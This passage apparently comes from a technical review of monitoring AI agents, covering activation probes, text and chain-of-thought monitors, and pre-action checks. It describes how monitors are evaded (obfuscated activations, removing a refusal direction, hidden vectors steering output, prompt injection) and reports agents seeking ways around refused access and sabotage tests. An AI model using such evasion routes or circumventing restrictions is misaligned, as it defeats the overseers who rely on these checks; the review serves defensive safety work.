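Some rules concern a system's whole future, but a monitor has only the record so far. Bollig's monitors therefore return a verdict of true, false or undecided. The table applies his classification to an agent, assuming that the monitor observes every relevant event but has no model of how the agent works.

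| Property | Can a finite record confirm it? | Can a finite record refute it? |
|---|---|---|
| The agent never writes outside its own folder | no | yes |
| The agent eventually submits a report | yes | no |
| The agent keeps returning to its idle state forever | no | no |
| The agent eventually stops retrying for good | no | no |

Bollig calls a property monitorable if, whatever has happened so far, some continuation would still produce a definite verdict. The first two properties are monitorable, but the last two are not, because an agent that has returned to idle a thousand times may never do so again, and one that has been busy for a month may return to idle tomorrow.

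Monitorable properties can also remain undecided indefinitely. If an agent has taken a million steps without writing outside its folder, the verdict on the first rule is still "undecided", because the next step could break it. A clean log is evidence that the agent has followed the rule so far, but concluding that it will continue to do so requires a further assumption about the agent.

Engineers can make an unmonitorable rule testable by adding a deadline. For example, the rule "the agent returns to idle at least once an hour" is broken as soon as an hour passes without a return to idle.

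A model of the system can also make a verdict possible. In another of Bollig's examples, either a recovery or an error will occur, but not both, and it will occur only once. Once the monitor detects the recovery, it can rule out a later error. That conclusion is only as reliable as the model, because the record alone does not rule one out.

### Rice's theorem

An overseer who has the program itself could try to work out its behaviour before running it, but a theorem that Henry Gordon Rice published in 1953 limits this. For any property of what programs compute that some programs have and others lack, no checking program can correctly determine, for every possible program, whether it has that property.

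Suppose a checker could always determine whether a program will delete a certain file. For any program Q, someone could write a new program that simulates Q in isolation and deletes the file exactly when Q finishes. The checker could then determine whether any given program finishes. Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no general method can do this, so such a checker cannot exist.

The theorem rules out a checker that always answers and is always right. It leaves several useful options:

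- People can prove that a particular program has a property. Nobody needs a general method to see that a three-line program that prints the date doesn't delete files.
- A checker can reject whatever it can't prove safe. Many compilers work this way when they check types, and as a result they reject some programs that would have run correctly.
- An operator can enforce a property instead of predicting it. If a harness runs an agent without permission to delete files, nobody has to work out whether the agent would have tried.

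Rice's theorem also assumes unlimited memory. A language model with a limited context can receive only a finite number of texts, so in principle someone could test all of them. But with a vocabulary of 150,000 tokens, there are about 6 × 10⁵¹ texts of ten tokens, so the obstacle for the model alone is the number of cases. The theorem becomes more relevant when an agent writes and runs programs.

Software can decide whether a property is monitorable for the finite systems in Bollig's notes, although the computation can be very large. Bollig adds that questions about what an observer can know quickly become undecidable once the model includes the exact times of events.

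### What the full text determines about a language model

A language model differs from a satellite in that an overseer can have both its weights, which are its complete internal mechanism, and every input it receives. The program draws tokens at random, but each one becomes part of the text, so anyone with the weights and the full text can recompute the activations, apart from small rounding differences.

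Gao draws a conclusion from this that he calls the information ceiling. Let O be everything an overseer can see when the monitor runs, let A be an activation that the model computes from O, and let Y be what the monitor should predict, such as whether the agent will carry out a malicious instruction. Then

A = f(O), so I(Y; A | O) = 0

where f is the model's fixed computation. The second expression is the conditional mutual information, which measures how much A adds to what O already reveals about Y. It is zero because O fixes A. It follows that the best possible rule based on O is at least as good as the best possible rule based on A, since a rule that uses A can always start from O and compute A first.

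The best possible rule may require far too much computation to be practical. The product of 4,129 and 7,853 contains no information beyond the two factors, but reading 32,425,037 from a screen is faster than multiplying. Similarly, a monitor that uses only the text might have to repeat much of the model's computation to get what a probe reads directly, or might need many more training examples to learn an equivalent rule.

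Gao measured part of this overhead. Copying one layer's activations from a 7-billion-parameter model caused no measurable delay with one request at a time, and a 0.067% delay with eight at once. In two of his four settings, the monitor that used only visible information relied on three forecasts by a separate 14-billion-parameter model. The probe therefore appears to need much less computation, but Gao did not give the two approaches equal computing power or test how much training data each needs, so he does not claim that the probe is more efficient. Activations improved detection in some settings, which shows that they helped monitors of limited size and doesn't contradict the ceiling.

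The ceiling applies only if O includes everything the model used. If an overseer lacks the system prompt (the provider's standing instructions) or part of the reasoning, the activations may contain information about the missing text.

### What activations determine about the text

*Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible* (Nikolaou, Mencattini and colleagues, 2025) proves that different texts almost never produce the same activations in standard transformers. The activations at the last token alone are almost always enough to identify the whole prompt.

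The proof uses the distance between the activations that two different prompts produce, as a function of the model's weights. This function is so smooth that it is either zero for all weights or zero only on a set of weights with zero volume. The researchers construct one choice of weights for which the distance isn't zero, which rules out the first case. Weights drawn at random therefore give the two prompts different activations with probability one. This remains true after ordinary training steps, because they can't move a set of weights with nonzero volume into the zero-volume set.

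The researchers also compared billions of prompt pairs on six models and found no two prompts with the same activations. Their recovery method, SIPIT, starts with the first token and tries candidates from the vocabulary until one reproduces the stored activations, then moves to the next token. It needs the activations at every position of a layer. Recovery from the last position alone is possible in principle, but the researchers leave finding an efficient method to future work. *Recovering Input Text from Hidden States* (2026) likewise treats it as settled that a unique answer exists, and considers finding it efficiently the hard part.

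The proof treats activations as exact real numbers, but computers round them. In Qwen3-14B, the residual stream at one position has 5,120 numbers of 16 bits each, so it can take at most 2⁸¹⁹²⁰ different values. With a vocabulary of 150,000 tokens, the number of possible texts exceeds this limit once they are longer than about 4,800 tokens. Some long texts must therefore have identical activations at the last position. Almost all of these texts are gibberish, and the tests suggest that such collisions between realistic prompts are extremely rare. Nikolaou and colleagues list quantization, which rounds numbers more coarsely to save memory, as a possible source of collisions.

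An operator who stores activations should therefore protect them as carefully as the conversations. *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization* (2026) extends the result to the complete list of next-token probabilities, which also almost surely identifies the prompt, at least when the numbers are exact. Earlier researchers have often recovered prompts from such lists in practice.

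### Overseers who see only part of the text

Someone who sees only the final answer learns much less about the internal state. A "yes" or "no" carries at most one bit. An agent that answers "yes" may have checked every file or none, and the answer doesn't show which. A token chosen freely from a vocabulary of 150,000 carries at most about 17 bits, while the residual stream at one position of one layer takes 81,920 bits to store.

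In *Meanings and Feelings of Large Language Models*, Liu, Soatto and colleagues (2024) applied the observability test to this situation. They treat the model's current window of text as the system's state. Each token the model writes enters that window, so a reader who sees only the output knows the whole state once the output has filled the window. A reader who also has the prompt knows it from the start. The "feelings" in the title are internal trajectories that don't show in the output, and the researchers don't claim that models are sentient.

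The result changes when the provider adds an input that the user can't see. In the main experiments, GPT-2 and LLaMA-2-7B generated up to 100 tokens, always choosing the most probable next token. The researchers varied the hidden part of the system and looked for the largest group of internal trajectories that produced identical text.

| What the user could not see | Largest group, GPT-2 | Largest group, LLaMA-2-7B |
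|---|---|---|
| A system prompt of one token | 35% | 20% |
| A vector made by averaging ten random tokens | 70% | 15% |
| The setting of a simple added memory | 80% | 30% |

A user can narrow down which system prompt a model was given by asking a well-chosen question. Liu and colleagues optimised a user prompt to make GPT-2's outputs differ as much as possible across 1,000 one-token system prompts. The largest group of system prompts that produced the same output fell to 1% of the total, which still left several possibilities.

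Both models are old, and a single extra token often has no effect on the output, so the percentages are weak evidence about current products. A real system prompt is much longer and probably affects the output more, but there are also many more possible prompts.

The researchers also showed how this could cause harm. They optimised a hidden vector so that LLaMA-2-7B's answer to "Are large language models dangerous?" began with the same sentence as its normal answer. The normal answer then continued with typical uses of such models, while the altered one told the reader to visit a website. Until that point the two texts were identical, although the internal states already differed. Finding such a vector took less than ten minutes on inexpensive graphics cards.

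Observability therefore depends on what data the observer has. The provider of a coding agent can have the full text and recompute the activations from it, while a user who receives only a summary of the reasoning faces the problem that Liu and colleagues studied.

Liu and colleagues prove that if a model's architecture feeds back lists of numbers instead of tokens, it can be impossible to determine the model's state from its outputs. An overseer with the weights and all the inputs could still recompute those numbers, but someone reading only the visible text might have no record of the intermediate steps.

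### Knowing the numbers without knowing what they represent

An overseer who has every activation knows the values exactly, but not what they mean. The same ambiguity exists in control theory. An engineer could describe the moving body by the sum and difference of its position and velocity, rewrite A and C to match, and predict exactly the same readings, so no measurement could show which pair of numbers is the correct description. Engineers use position and velocity because they know what each refers to in the physical world.

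Nobody assigned such meanings to the numbers in a trained language model. Rotating the residual stream, as in Elhage and colleagues' argument, changes the description in the same way. An overseer with all the activations can therefore calculate the probability of the next token without knowing whether any combination of those numbers represents, say, the belief that the user has approved a command.

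When researchers train a probe to link a combination of activations to a name such as "deception", the name comes from the examples they labelled. Gao warns that a probe's good performance does not imply hidden intent. If most of the deceptive examples in the training data mention money, a probe that detects talk of money will score well on similar data. To find out what the probe has learned, researchers would need to test it on honest texts about money and deceptive texts about something else.

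## What can be read from a model's activations while it runs?

A probe that runs on the same GPU as the model needs to export only its score. For Qwen3-14B, that replaces about 0.41 MB of residual-stream data per token with a two-byte number.

### How a linear probe works

Suppose an operator wants to detect requests for help with cyberattacks. Building a linear probe takes five steps:

1. Collect texts and label each one as harmful or harmless.
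2. Run the model on every text and save the residual stream at one layer.
3. Fit one weight for each number in the stream, plus a constant, so that the weighted sum is high for harmful texts and low for harmless ones.
4. Choose a way to combine the sums for a text's tokens into one score, which is called pooling.
5. Set a threshold using harmless texts that played no part in the training.

The table shows an invented probe applied to a three-token text in a model whose residual stream has only three numbers. The probe's weights are 2, −0.5 and 1, and its constant is −1.5.

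| Token | Activations | Weighted sum plus constant |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.8, −1.2, 0.5 | 1.6 + 0.6 + 0.5 − 1.5 = 1.2 |
| 2 | 0.1, 0.4, 0.3 | 0.2 − 0.2 + 0.3 − 1.5 = −1.2 |
| 3 | 1.5, −0.6, 1.2 | 3.0 + 0.3 + 1.2 − 1.5 = 3.0 |

The mean of the three sums is 1.0 and the maximum is 3.0. The function 1 / (1 + e⁻ˢ) converts a sum s to a score between 0 and 1, which gives 0.73 for the mean and 0.95 for the maximum. With a threshold of 0.9, the probe raises an alarm if it pools by maximum but not if it pools by mean.

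When harmful texts are rare, a probe score of 0.95 can mean much less than a 95% chance that a text is harmful. Researchers usually train probes on equal numbers of harmful and harmless texts, and on that mix a well-calibrated score of 0.95 means odds of about 20 to 1 that a text is harmful. If only one text in a million is harmful in practice, the same evidence gives odds of about 20 in a million, or 1 in 50,000.

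The probe needs little computation because it uses activations the model has already computed. With 5,120 numbers in the stream, it takes about 10,000 additions and multiplications per token, while a forward pass through a 14-billion-parameter model takes about 28 billion. Reading every layer takes more computation, but still not much. In *Constitutional Classifiers++*, Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026) calculate that a probe on 46 layers of 4,096 numbers each needs about 377,000 operations per token. A separate classifier with 4 billion parameters would need about 8 billion.

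Probes are also fast enough for real-time use. *Safety Beyond the Interface* (Khatri, Prabhu and Neogi, 2026) used a much larger probe than these, a six-layer network with 12.6 million parameters. It ran in under a millisecond, while generation by the model typically takes 50 to 500 milliseconds. A harness could easily wait for the probe's result before executing a command.

### Accuracy compared with text monitors

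In *Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes*, McKenzie, Pawar and colleagues (2025) compared probes with language models that classify the same text. Both were meant to detect interactions in which the model's output could have serious consequences, such as requests for medical advice, whether or not anyone was misbehaving. The probes used activations from layer 31 of the 80 layers in Llama-3.3-70B.

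OpenAI's GPT-4o wrote the training examples. In early versions, certain words revealed the correct label, so the researchers changed how they generated examples and removed those that a simple word-counting classifier could label correctly. They then tested the probe on six datasets from other sources, including medical dialogues, tool requests and prompts meant to provoke harmful answers.

The probe needed about a million times less computation than the language-model monitors, and its AUROC was similar to that of monitors with 8 to 12 billion parameters. But at a false-alarm rate of 1%, it detected 43% of the high-stakes cases, compared with 55% for the best language model. Adding as few as 32 examples from the setting where the probe would be used improved it. GPT-4o also labelled the test data, so the results partly measure agreement with GPT-4o. The researchers checked a sample by hand,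 and the labels mostly matched their own.

Guan, Chen and Pan (2026) made a closer comparison in *When Do Model Internals Help?*, using harmful and safe responses that Qwen2.5-32B had written itself. One text monitor was Qwen3Guard, a safety classifier with 4 billion parameters. The other was a 7-billion-parameter model that they fine-tuned (trained further) on examples of the task. Each monitor scored complete responses and, in a second test, responses as Qwen2.5-32B wrote them.

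| Monitor | AUROC, complete responses | Harmful responses detected during writing | Safe responses with an alarm during writing | Median position of first alarm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probe, mean over all tokens | 0.982 | 90.8% | 8.1% | 29% of the way through |
| Probe, rolling mean | 0.971 | 91.3% | 1.7% | 14% |
| Qwen3Guard | 0.996 | 94.8% | 5.8% | 3% |
| Fine-tuned 7B model | 0.995 | 57.5% | 16.3% | 16% |

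The text monitors were more accurate on complete responses. While the model was still writing, the rolling probe raised the fewest false alarms, but Qwen3Guard detected more, and earlier. The study did not establish whether any of these alarms came before the harmful part of the response.

The probes' thresholds were also less dependable than Qwen3Guard's. Guan and colleagues set thresholds on one sample of complete responses to allow 5% false alarms. On the test responses, the false-alarm rate was 19.0% for the mean probe and 12.2% for the rolling probe, but only 5.6% for Qwen3Guard. An operator with a fixed limit on alarms would have had to readjust the probes' thresholds.

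The clearest advantage of the probes was that they needed much less computation. Qwen3Guard used about 760,000 times as many operations as the rolling probe. This ratio holds only if the probe reuses activations from the model that is generating the response. If the operator has to run the text through another model to get activations, the extra forward pass cancels most of the saving.

### Harmful requests in very long prompts

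The choice of pooling can determine whether a probe works. At Google DeepMind, Kramár, Engels and colleagues (*Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, 2026) developed probes to detect cyberattack requests in prompts to Gemini 2.5 Flash. They trained most of the probes on short prompts, then tested them on prompts close to a million tokens long, with harmful requests placed before, after or between large blocks of code.

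Averaging over all tokens hides a short request in a long text. Suppose each of the request's 100 tokens has a weighted sum of 8, and every other token has −2. The mean is about 4.7 if there are 50 other tokens, but about −2.0 if there are 900,000, in which case the request raises it by only 0.001.

An attention probe, which learns how much weight to give each token, reduces this problem but does not solve it. To address this, the researchers computed a weighted average within each window of ten consecutive tokens and used the highest result. In the example above, a window inside the request has an average of 8 no matter how long the rest of the prompt is.

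| Classifier | Missed attacks in long prompts | False alarms on ordinary long prompts | Weighted error, all tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear probe, mean | 99.1% | 0.5% | 6.2% |
| Attention probe | 87.9% | 0.0% | 3.5% |
| Attention probe, also trained on long prompts | 1.3% | 1.2% | 2.4% |
| Rolling-window attention probe | 3.0% | 1.2% | 2.6% |
| Highest single tokens, 20 heads | 0.0% | 82.1% | 38.1% |
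| Gemini 2.5 Flash as a text monitor | 6.1% | 0.7% | 2.0% |

The probe in the fifth row fails in the opposite way. It adds up the highest single-token values from 20 separate scoring rules, or heads. Each head is more likely to produce a stray high value on a longer prompt, much as checking one trajectory repeatedly makes a false alarm more likely. Averaging over ten tokens reduces the effect of a single stray value.

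Training on long prompts also worked, but it cost 22 times as much as training on short ones. The rolling-window probe was nearly as accurate without that expense.

In the paper's results table, one probe, a variant of the rolling-window design, had a weighted error of 2.50%, compared with 2.04% for Gemini 2.5 Flash and 2.21% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. The table therefore doesn't support the claim in the paper's text that this probe outperformed all the language models. The probe's advantage is that it came close to them at less than a ten-thousandth of the cost.

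The rolling-window probe still missed 26% of attacks that developed over several turns of conversation and 42% of attacks that another model had disguised as part of a story. Flash missed 14% and 21%, respectively. According to Kramár and colleagues, the work informed the probes that Google now uses in Gemini, but those miss rates are a reason not to rely on a probe alone.

### A probe as the first stage of a cascade

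False alarms matter less in a first stage than in a complete monitor, because they only trigger another check. Kramár and colleagues used their probe's decision when its score was very high or very low, and sent the uncertain 8% of cases to Gemini 2.5 Flash. The combination had a lower error than either classifier alone, although the uncertainty was large. McKenzie and colleagues also found that a probe and a language model did better together, even when the language model was the weaker of the two.

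Anthropic built its 2026 classifiers this way. They block requests for help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. A probe scores the exchange while the model writes, so the system can stop a response before it is complete.

Training such a probe is difficult because the labels apply to whole exchanges. If two exchanges begin identically but only one turns harmful, ordinary training would count the shared opening once as harmful and once as harmless, pushing its score towards 0.5 although nothing harmful had happened yet. Cunningham and colleagues therefore gave the most weight in training to the tokens that the probe scored as most harmful. Low scores on harmless openings then add almost nothing to the training loss, while confident false alarms add a lot. They also averaged the scores over 16 tokens.

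The researchers tested the probe on about 7,000 exchanges in which human testers had tried to extract weapons information. About 1.4% of the attacks succeeded when the probe used every layer, and more succeeded when it used fewer. The probe performed better than the smaller of two language-model classifiers and almost as well as the larger one, but it flagged harmless scientific requests more often.

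In the final system, the probe sends suspicious exchanges to a classifier based on Claude Haiku 4.5, and a weighted average of the two scores decides the outcome. Anthropic ran this system on real traffic to Claude Sonnet 4.5 throughout December 2025. The probe sent about 5.5% of traffic to the classifier, and the system flagged 0.05% of all traffic, so about one in 110 of the exchanges sent to the classifier led to a refusal. The system used about a fortieth of the computation needed to run a single language-model classifier on all traffic.

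The false-alarm rate can't be much above 0.05%, because that figure already includes any harmful requests. Even that rate would be too high if people had to review every alarm, but the system refuses requests automatically.

Testers spent an estimated 1,736 hours and made about 198,000 attempts to defeat the system. They found one attack that drew detailed answers to most of the eight target questions, but none that worked on all eight. Anthropic was evaluating its own product, but the result is stronger evidence than a fixed test set would provide, because the testers could adapt their attacks to the system's responses.

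The two stages also made different mistakes. On the testers' exchanges, the probe's scores correlated less with the language-model classifier's scores than two language-model classifiers' scores did with each other. A probe may therefore add more to a cascade than a second text monitor would.

### Readings that people can interpret

A linear probe's weights don't explain its decisions, because the activations they multiply aren't labelled with meanings. Researchers try to find features they can label by training a sparse autoencoder, a network that rewrites the residual stream as a longer list of features. Each feature is a weighted sum of the activations, set to zero unless it passes a threshold. Researchers train the network to rebuild the original activations from only a few non-zero features. They then examine the texts in which a feature is active and write a description, such as "legal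 advice" or "Python errors", though some features have no clear description.

Spanioli and David (2026), in *GATEWATCH*, build probes from a handful of these features. Each feature is either active or inactive, and the probe combines them with logical operations. An invented example for detecting fraud is

alarm = (asks for a password OR asks for card details) AND NOT security training

A person can read the whole rule and see why it raised an alarm, which also helps them find shortcuts in the training data. They would easily notice if a rule for detecting deception contained only a feature for money, but would miss this problem in thousands of numerical weights.

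On 24 classification tasks with Gemma-2-9B, an open Google model, GateWatch's probes used 3.8 features on average and reached a mean accuracy of 80.5%. Probes that used all of the roughly 16,000 features at the last token of layer 20 reached 81.7%. GateWatch had an advantage because it could choose features from any layer and any token. When it was restricted to the same layer and token, it was 7.6 percentage points behind. The best probe on the raw activations was more accurate than GateWatch.

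An accuracy of 80% is also far too low for monitoring rare events. If the error rate were the same on harmful and harmless cases, about 20% of harmless cases would trigger false alarms. GateWatch is more promising for explaining alarms, or as one of many inputs to a later stage.

GateWatch needs little enough computation to run alongside the model. A full sparse autoencoder for one layer of Gemma-2-9B needs about 59 million weights just to compute its features, and each layer needs its own autoencoder. GateWatch computes only the features used in its rules. With 1,000 such probes running at once, the server kept 97% to 98% of its normal throughput.

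Another method, the logit lens, translates the residual stream into words. A researcher writing as nostalgebraist described it in 2020. It multiplies the stream at a middle layer by the matrix that normally follows the last layer, which gives a score for every token in the vocabulary. These scores show what the model would be likely to write if the remaining layers did nothing. An engineer might see a word's score rise over several layers even though the word doesn't appear in the output.

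The logit lens requires a lot of computation when used as a monitor. With activations of 5,120 numbers and a vocabulary of 150,000 tokens, it takes about 1.5 billion operations per token at each layer. Applying it to all 40 layers of Qwen3-14B would take about 61 billion operations per token, more than twice as many as the forward pass. An operator could instead run it at one or two layers, or on cases that a probe had already flagged. The readings are also less reliable in early layers, whose activations may not yet be in a form that the final matrix can use.

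### Detecting unusual activations

A probe needs labelled examples of the harm it should detect, while anomaly detection needs only examples of ordinary work. The software records activations during normal use, estimates their averages and how they vary together, and raises an alarm when a new activation is too far from that pattern.

Suppose two activations each have a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, and normally rise and fall together with a correlation of 0.9. A standard measure of departure, the squared Mahalanobis distance, is

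(x² − 1.8xy + y²) / 0.19

For the readings 2 and 2, this is about 4.2, which is fairly ordinary. For 2 and −2, it is 80. A limit check would treat the two cases alike because each value is only two standard deviations from its mean, but the second combination almost never occurs in normal operation.

With 5,120 numbers in the residual stream, the software has to estimate about 13 million such relationships, which requires a lot of normal data. Scoring a token then takes about 52 million operations, which is 5,000 times as many as a linear probe but still a small fraction of a forward pass.

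*A Simple Unified Framework for Detecting Out-of-Distribution Samples and Adversarial Attacks* (Lee et al., 2018) applied this distance to the activations of image classifiers and successfully detected images unlike the training data and images that an attacker had altered. These tests had a well-defined normal class, such as photographs of ten kinds of object, but a general-purpose agent has no equivalent class.

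In *Relative Representations Enable Portable White-Box Monitoring Across Language Models*, Bakker and Louizos (2026) measured how far language models' activations for new texts were from their activations for a fixed set of example texts. Real conversations were farther from the examples than curated test prompts were, and probes trained on the curated prompts were less reliable on real conversations. Distance may therefore be more useful as a warning that a probe is working outside its training data than as a warning of a problem with the agent.

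Attackers can also search for inputs that keep the activations looking normal. In *Obfuscated Activations Bypass LLM Latent-Space Defenses*, Bailey and colleagues used such inputs to defeat probes, sparse autoencoders and anomaly detectors. Against some probes for harmful requests, detection often fell from 100% to zero while 90% of the attacks still worked. The attackers optimised their inputs against the monitor, which is much harder without access to the model's internals. On a complex coding task, hiding the activations also made the model perform worse.

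### Does a high score reveal the internal state?

A probe may give a high score because of something that accompanies the property it is meant to detect, such as talk of money. Kramár and colleagues tested for this with harmless questions about computer security, such as how a well-known breach had happened. Their rolling-window probe raised false alarms on 6.7% of these, compared with 0.7% of ordinary short prompts, so its score partly reflects the topic. Text monitors have the same weakness, and Gemini 2.5 Flash flagged 14% of the security questions. Adding such questions to the training data helps, but only against confusions that someone has anticipated.

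Khatri and colleagues take the success of their probe as support for a stronger claim, that a model "already knows" that a prompt is harmful. The probe's F1 score, which combines precision and recall, was 99% on one dataset and about 83% on two others. But a transformer's activations almost always identify the entire prompt, so they contain whatever a classifier could learn from the text. A probe with 12.6 million parameters may do much of the classification itself, in which case its success reveals little about what the model has computed.

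A linear probe is better evidence than a more complex one, because it can only add up information that the activations already hold in a simple form. To measure how much a probe learns by itself, Hewitt and Liang trained probes on randomly assigned labels as well as real ones in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks* (2019). If a probe does almost as well on the random labels, its accuracy reflects its own capacity to memorise.

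Even information in a simple form may not affect the model's behaviour. Bakker and Louizos trained probes to pick out the correct answer to multiple-choice questions from a model's activations just before it answered. On TruthfulQA, a set of questions about common misconceptions, Llama-3.2-3B was the least accurate of the models they tested, yet a probe trained on its activations still did well. The model may have had the information needed to identify correct answers without using it, or the probe may have learned how true statements are worded in the dataset.

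To test whether a model uses a piece of information, a researcher has to change the activations. In the three-number example, the first token's activations were 0.8, −1.2 and 0.5. Subtracting the right multiple of the probe's weights changes them to about −0.23, −0.94 and −0.01, which makes the weighted sum zero before the constant is added. The researcher then runs the remaining layers on the changed numbers. If the model behaves differently, and equally large changes in random directions have no such effect, the model probably uses the direction of the probe's weights.

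Changing a single direction in a model's activations can change its behavior. *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction* (Arditi et al., 2024) reports that chat models largely stopped refusing harmful requests when one direction was removed from their activations, and that adding it made them refuse harmless ones.

Adding a probe's direction to a model's activations may have little effect on its behavior. Guan and colleagues tried this on three models to make them safer. The attack success rate went from 41.1% to 40.9% for one type of attack and from 28.8% to 28.9% for another. These models were smaller than the one in their monitoring tests, so the study does not show that the same direction worked for detection but not for control. The intervention may also have been too weak, or the models may have had the same information elsewhere in the network.

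An operator can use a probe without knowing whether the signal it detects causes the behaviour or only correlates with it. A probe that tracks a correlate can still raise useful alarms while the correlation holds, just as a smoke detector is useful even though smoke doesn't cause the fire. The distinction matters when someone uses the probe's score to explain an action or to attribute an intention to the model. It also matters when conditions change, because the correlation may then fail.

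### Probes after a model update

A probe can also fail because the model has changed. Duan (2026, *Do Activation Monitors Survive Model Updates?*) trained probes on two small open models, updated the models and applied the old probes unchanged. The updates included several kinds of quantization and LoRA, a common form of fine-tuning that trains a small set of added weights.

| Update | Probes whose AUROC fell by at least 0.05 | Probes whose AUROC ended below 0.70 |
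|---|---|---|
| Quantization | 1–3% | 0% |
| LoRA fine-tuning | 43% | 14% |
| LoRA fine-tuning of a quantized model | 54% | 14% |

Probes for personal information were the most fragile, with a large drop in 57% of cases, compared with 8% for probes that distinguished unsafe requests from safe ones that sounded unsafe. AUROC also understated the damage. Across all updates, the median AUROC of the harmfulness probes fell by 0.024, but their median detection rate at a 1% false-alarm rate fell by 10 percentage points.

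New probes trained on the updated models recovered most of the lost accuracy, so the information had usually survived the update but lay in a different direction. Duan could also repair the old probes without labelled examples by realigning the new activations with the old ones. This worked in all 111 cases that needed repair, though a larger model or longer training might change the activations more.

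Moving a probe to a different model is harder. Bakker and Louizos tested ordinary probes on Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B, which have the same number of layers and the same width, and found that a probe from one performed at chance on the other. They instead described each text by the angles between its activations and those for a shared set of example texts. These angles are often similar across models even though the individual activation values differ. In the main tests, probes trained on the angles kept on average at least 85% of their AUROC above chance when moved to another model. They also held up better than ordinary probes after fine-tuning.

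Transferred probes did not always work. One that predicted whether a solution to a maths problem would be correct had an AUROC of 0.524 on GPT-OSS-20B, barely better than guessing. A probe trained on that model reached about 0.785, so the activations contained information that the transferred probe had missed. Operators need to test a reused probe on labelled examples from the new model before they treat its low scores as reassuring.

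## What do written reasoning and action logs reveal, and what do they miss?

An agent's commands and chain of thought are already in words, so a second language model can monitor them without a probe. The software around such a monitor typically works in four steps:

1. It gives the monitor a list of rules describing what counts as misbehaviour and how serious each kind is.
2. It adds the trajectory, or the latest part of it, including the user's request, the agent's reasoning, its tool calls and their results.
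3. It asks the monitor for a category, a severity level and a short explanation.
4. Depending on the level, it stores the result, puts the case in a queue for review, or calls a person at once.

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes a severity scale from 0 to 4. Level 3 is for behaviour that a reasonable user would probably not expect and would strongly object to, such as deleting cloud data without asking or disabling a monitoring system. Level 4 is for behaviour that the monitor classifies as part of a broader plan at odds with what people intended.

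OpenAI applied the scale to 54,218 past tasks from its coding agent, Codex. It removed the last turn of each conversation, had Astra and its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, each write a new one, and used another language model to simulate the tools.

| Severity level | GPT-6 Astra | GPT-5.6 Sol |
|---|---|---|
| 1 or 2 | 13.62% of tasks | 19.46% of tasks |
| 3 | 34 tasks (0.063%) | 73 tasks (0.135%) |
| 4 | none | none |

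People would have to read about 7,400 Astra tasks if they reviewed every one with a flag, but only 34 if they were called in just for flags at level 3 or above.

The grades are only as reliable as the monitor's information about what the user authorised, and often nobody has written that down. Chetan Arora, a cybersecurity academic at Monash University, told The Indian Express in *When AI agents slip the leash* that if companies never specify an agent's limits, they will end up checking it against a vague sense of good behaviour.

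### OpenAI's monitor of its coding agents

Coding agents inside an AI company are a demanding test for a monitor because they can access some of the company's systems and read the code behind its safeguards. In March 2026, OpenAI described how it monitors its own agents. *OpenAI monitors internal coding agents for risky conduct* (Tarre, 2026) reports that a model called GPT-5.4 Thinking reads the whole conversation, including the chain of thought and tool outputs, within 30 minutes of the interaction ending. People see only the cases it flags.

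Over five months, the system covered tens of millions of trajectories. About 1,000 conversations triggered moderate alerts, many because staff had provoked misbehaviour as a test. No real conversation triggered an alert at the highest level.

If there were 20 million trajectories in total, there was one moderate alert for every 20,000. Reviewing all the alerts at 15 minutes each would take 250 hours, or less than two hours a day, which is well within what a small team can handle.

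The alerts also led to improvements. In one case, an agent that was refused access kept looking for a way around the restriction before settling on a compliant approach. OpenAI found that its own standing instructions had encouraged this and rewrote them, which made such incidents less frequent but did not end them.

### What the absence of top-level alerts can show

The absence of alerts at the highest level is evidence about the agents only if the monitor would have caught such a case. Suppose that k trajectories deserved the highest level and the monitor detects each one with probability D. If its misses are independent, the chance of no alert at all is

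(1 − D)ᵏ

The table gives the largest k for which this chance is still at least 5%.

| Detection rate D | Top-level trajectories that could plausibly go unnoticed |
|---|---|
| 90% | 1 |
| 50% | 4 |
| 10% | 28 |
| 1% | 298 |

Tarre reports that OpenAI could not yet confidently measure how often the monitor misses misbehaviour in real traffic, so we don't know which row applies. The monitor detected every attempt in a test where an agent tried to sabotage code, but OpenAI acknowledged that the test was easier than real use in several respects. The monitor also flagged every incident that employees had reported separately, but people had noticed those incidents, so they were probably among the easier ones to detect.

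The monitor's misses may not be independent. If it has a blind spot for one kind of plan, it could miss every instance. The monitoring system also left up to 0.1% of traffic uncovered, which would be up to 20,000 of 20 million trajectories.

The result is still good evidence that openly stated plans to deceive or sabotage were very rare in the traffic OpenAI monitored, but it is much weaker evidence about plans that left few traces in the agents' reasoning or actions.

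The system also did not review actions in real time. If an agent deleted a directory 10 minutes into a 3-hour session, the review could come 3 hours and 20 minutes after the deletion. OpenAI said a shorter delay would make the monitor more useful for security and might eventually let it check actions before they run.

### Checks before an action runs

OpenAI released a check of that kind for Codex in April 2026. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) explains that Codex normally works in a sandbox, a restricted environment where it can read files, edit one set of folders and run local commands. The check is real-time monitoring in the strict sense, because when Codex requests an action outside the sandbox, the action waits until a separate model has approved or denied it.

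In an illustrative sample of 10,000 actions, 9,280 stayed inside the sandbox. Auto-review approved 713 of the other 720 and denied seven. Codex found a safer way to continue after four of the denials and stopped to ask the user after the other three.

The researchers measured detection mostly on artificial cases, because real traffic contains few dangerous actions. Auto-review denied 90.3% of actions in which an overeager agent would have caused harm and 99.3% of actions that resulted from three types of prompt injection. The prompt injection rate fell to 90.2% when destructive deletions and data tampering were included, although the researchers often agreed that the additional misses were not serious.

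An outside test of Auto-review gave less favourable results. Anthropic commissioned Trajectory Labs to try 72 prompt-injection scenarios ten times each. Against GPT-5.6 Sol in Codex, 19.03% of the attempts succeeded without permission checks and 5.83% succeeded with Auto-review, so the check stopped about 70% of the attacks that would otherwise have worked. Anthropic sells a competing product, and OpenAI has since updated Auto-review.

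No attack succeeded against Anthropic's own models in auto mode. But only 0.09% had succeeded on average against its latest models without any checks, so this test provides little evidence of how much protection auto mode adds.

Auto-review examines only actions that would leave the sandbox, so it misses most of what an agent does. Trębacz and colleagues warn against relying on it to stop a model that is hiding its intent. Such a model could make a request that looks harmless, or do damage inside the sandbox.

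### Why single actions are too small a unit

Reading a customer list and uploading a file are both routine for an office agent. Uploading the customer list to a public website is a data breach, but a monitor that judges each command separately may approve both the read and the upload.

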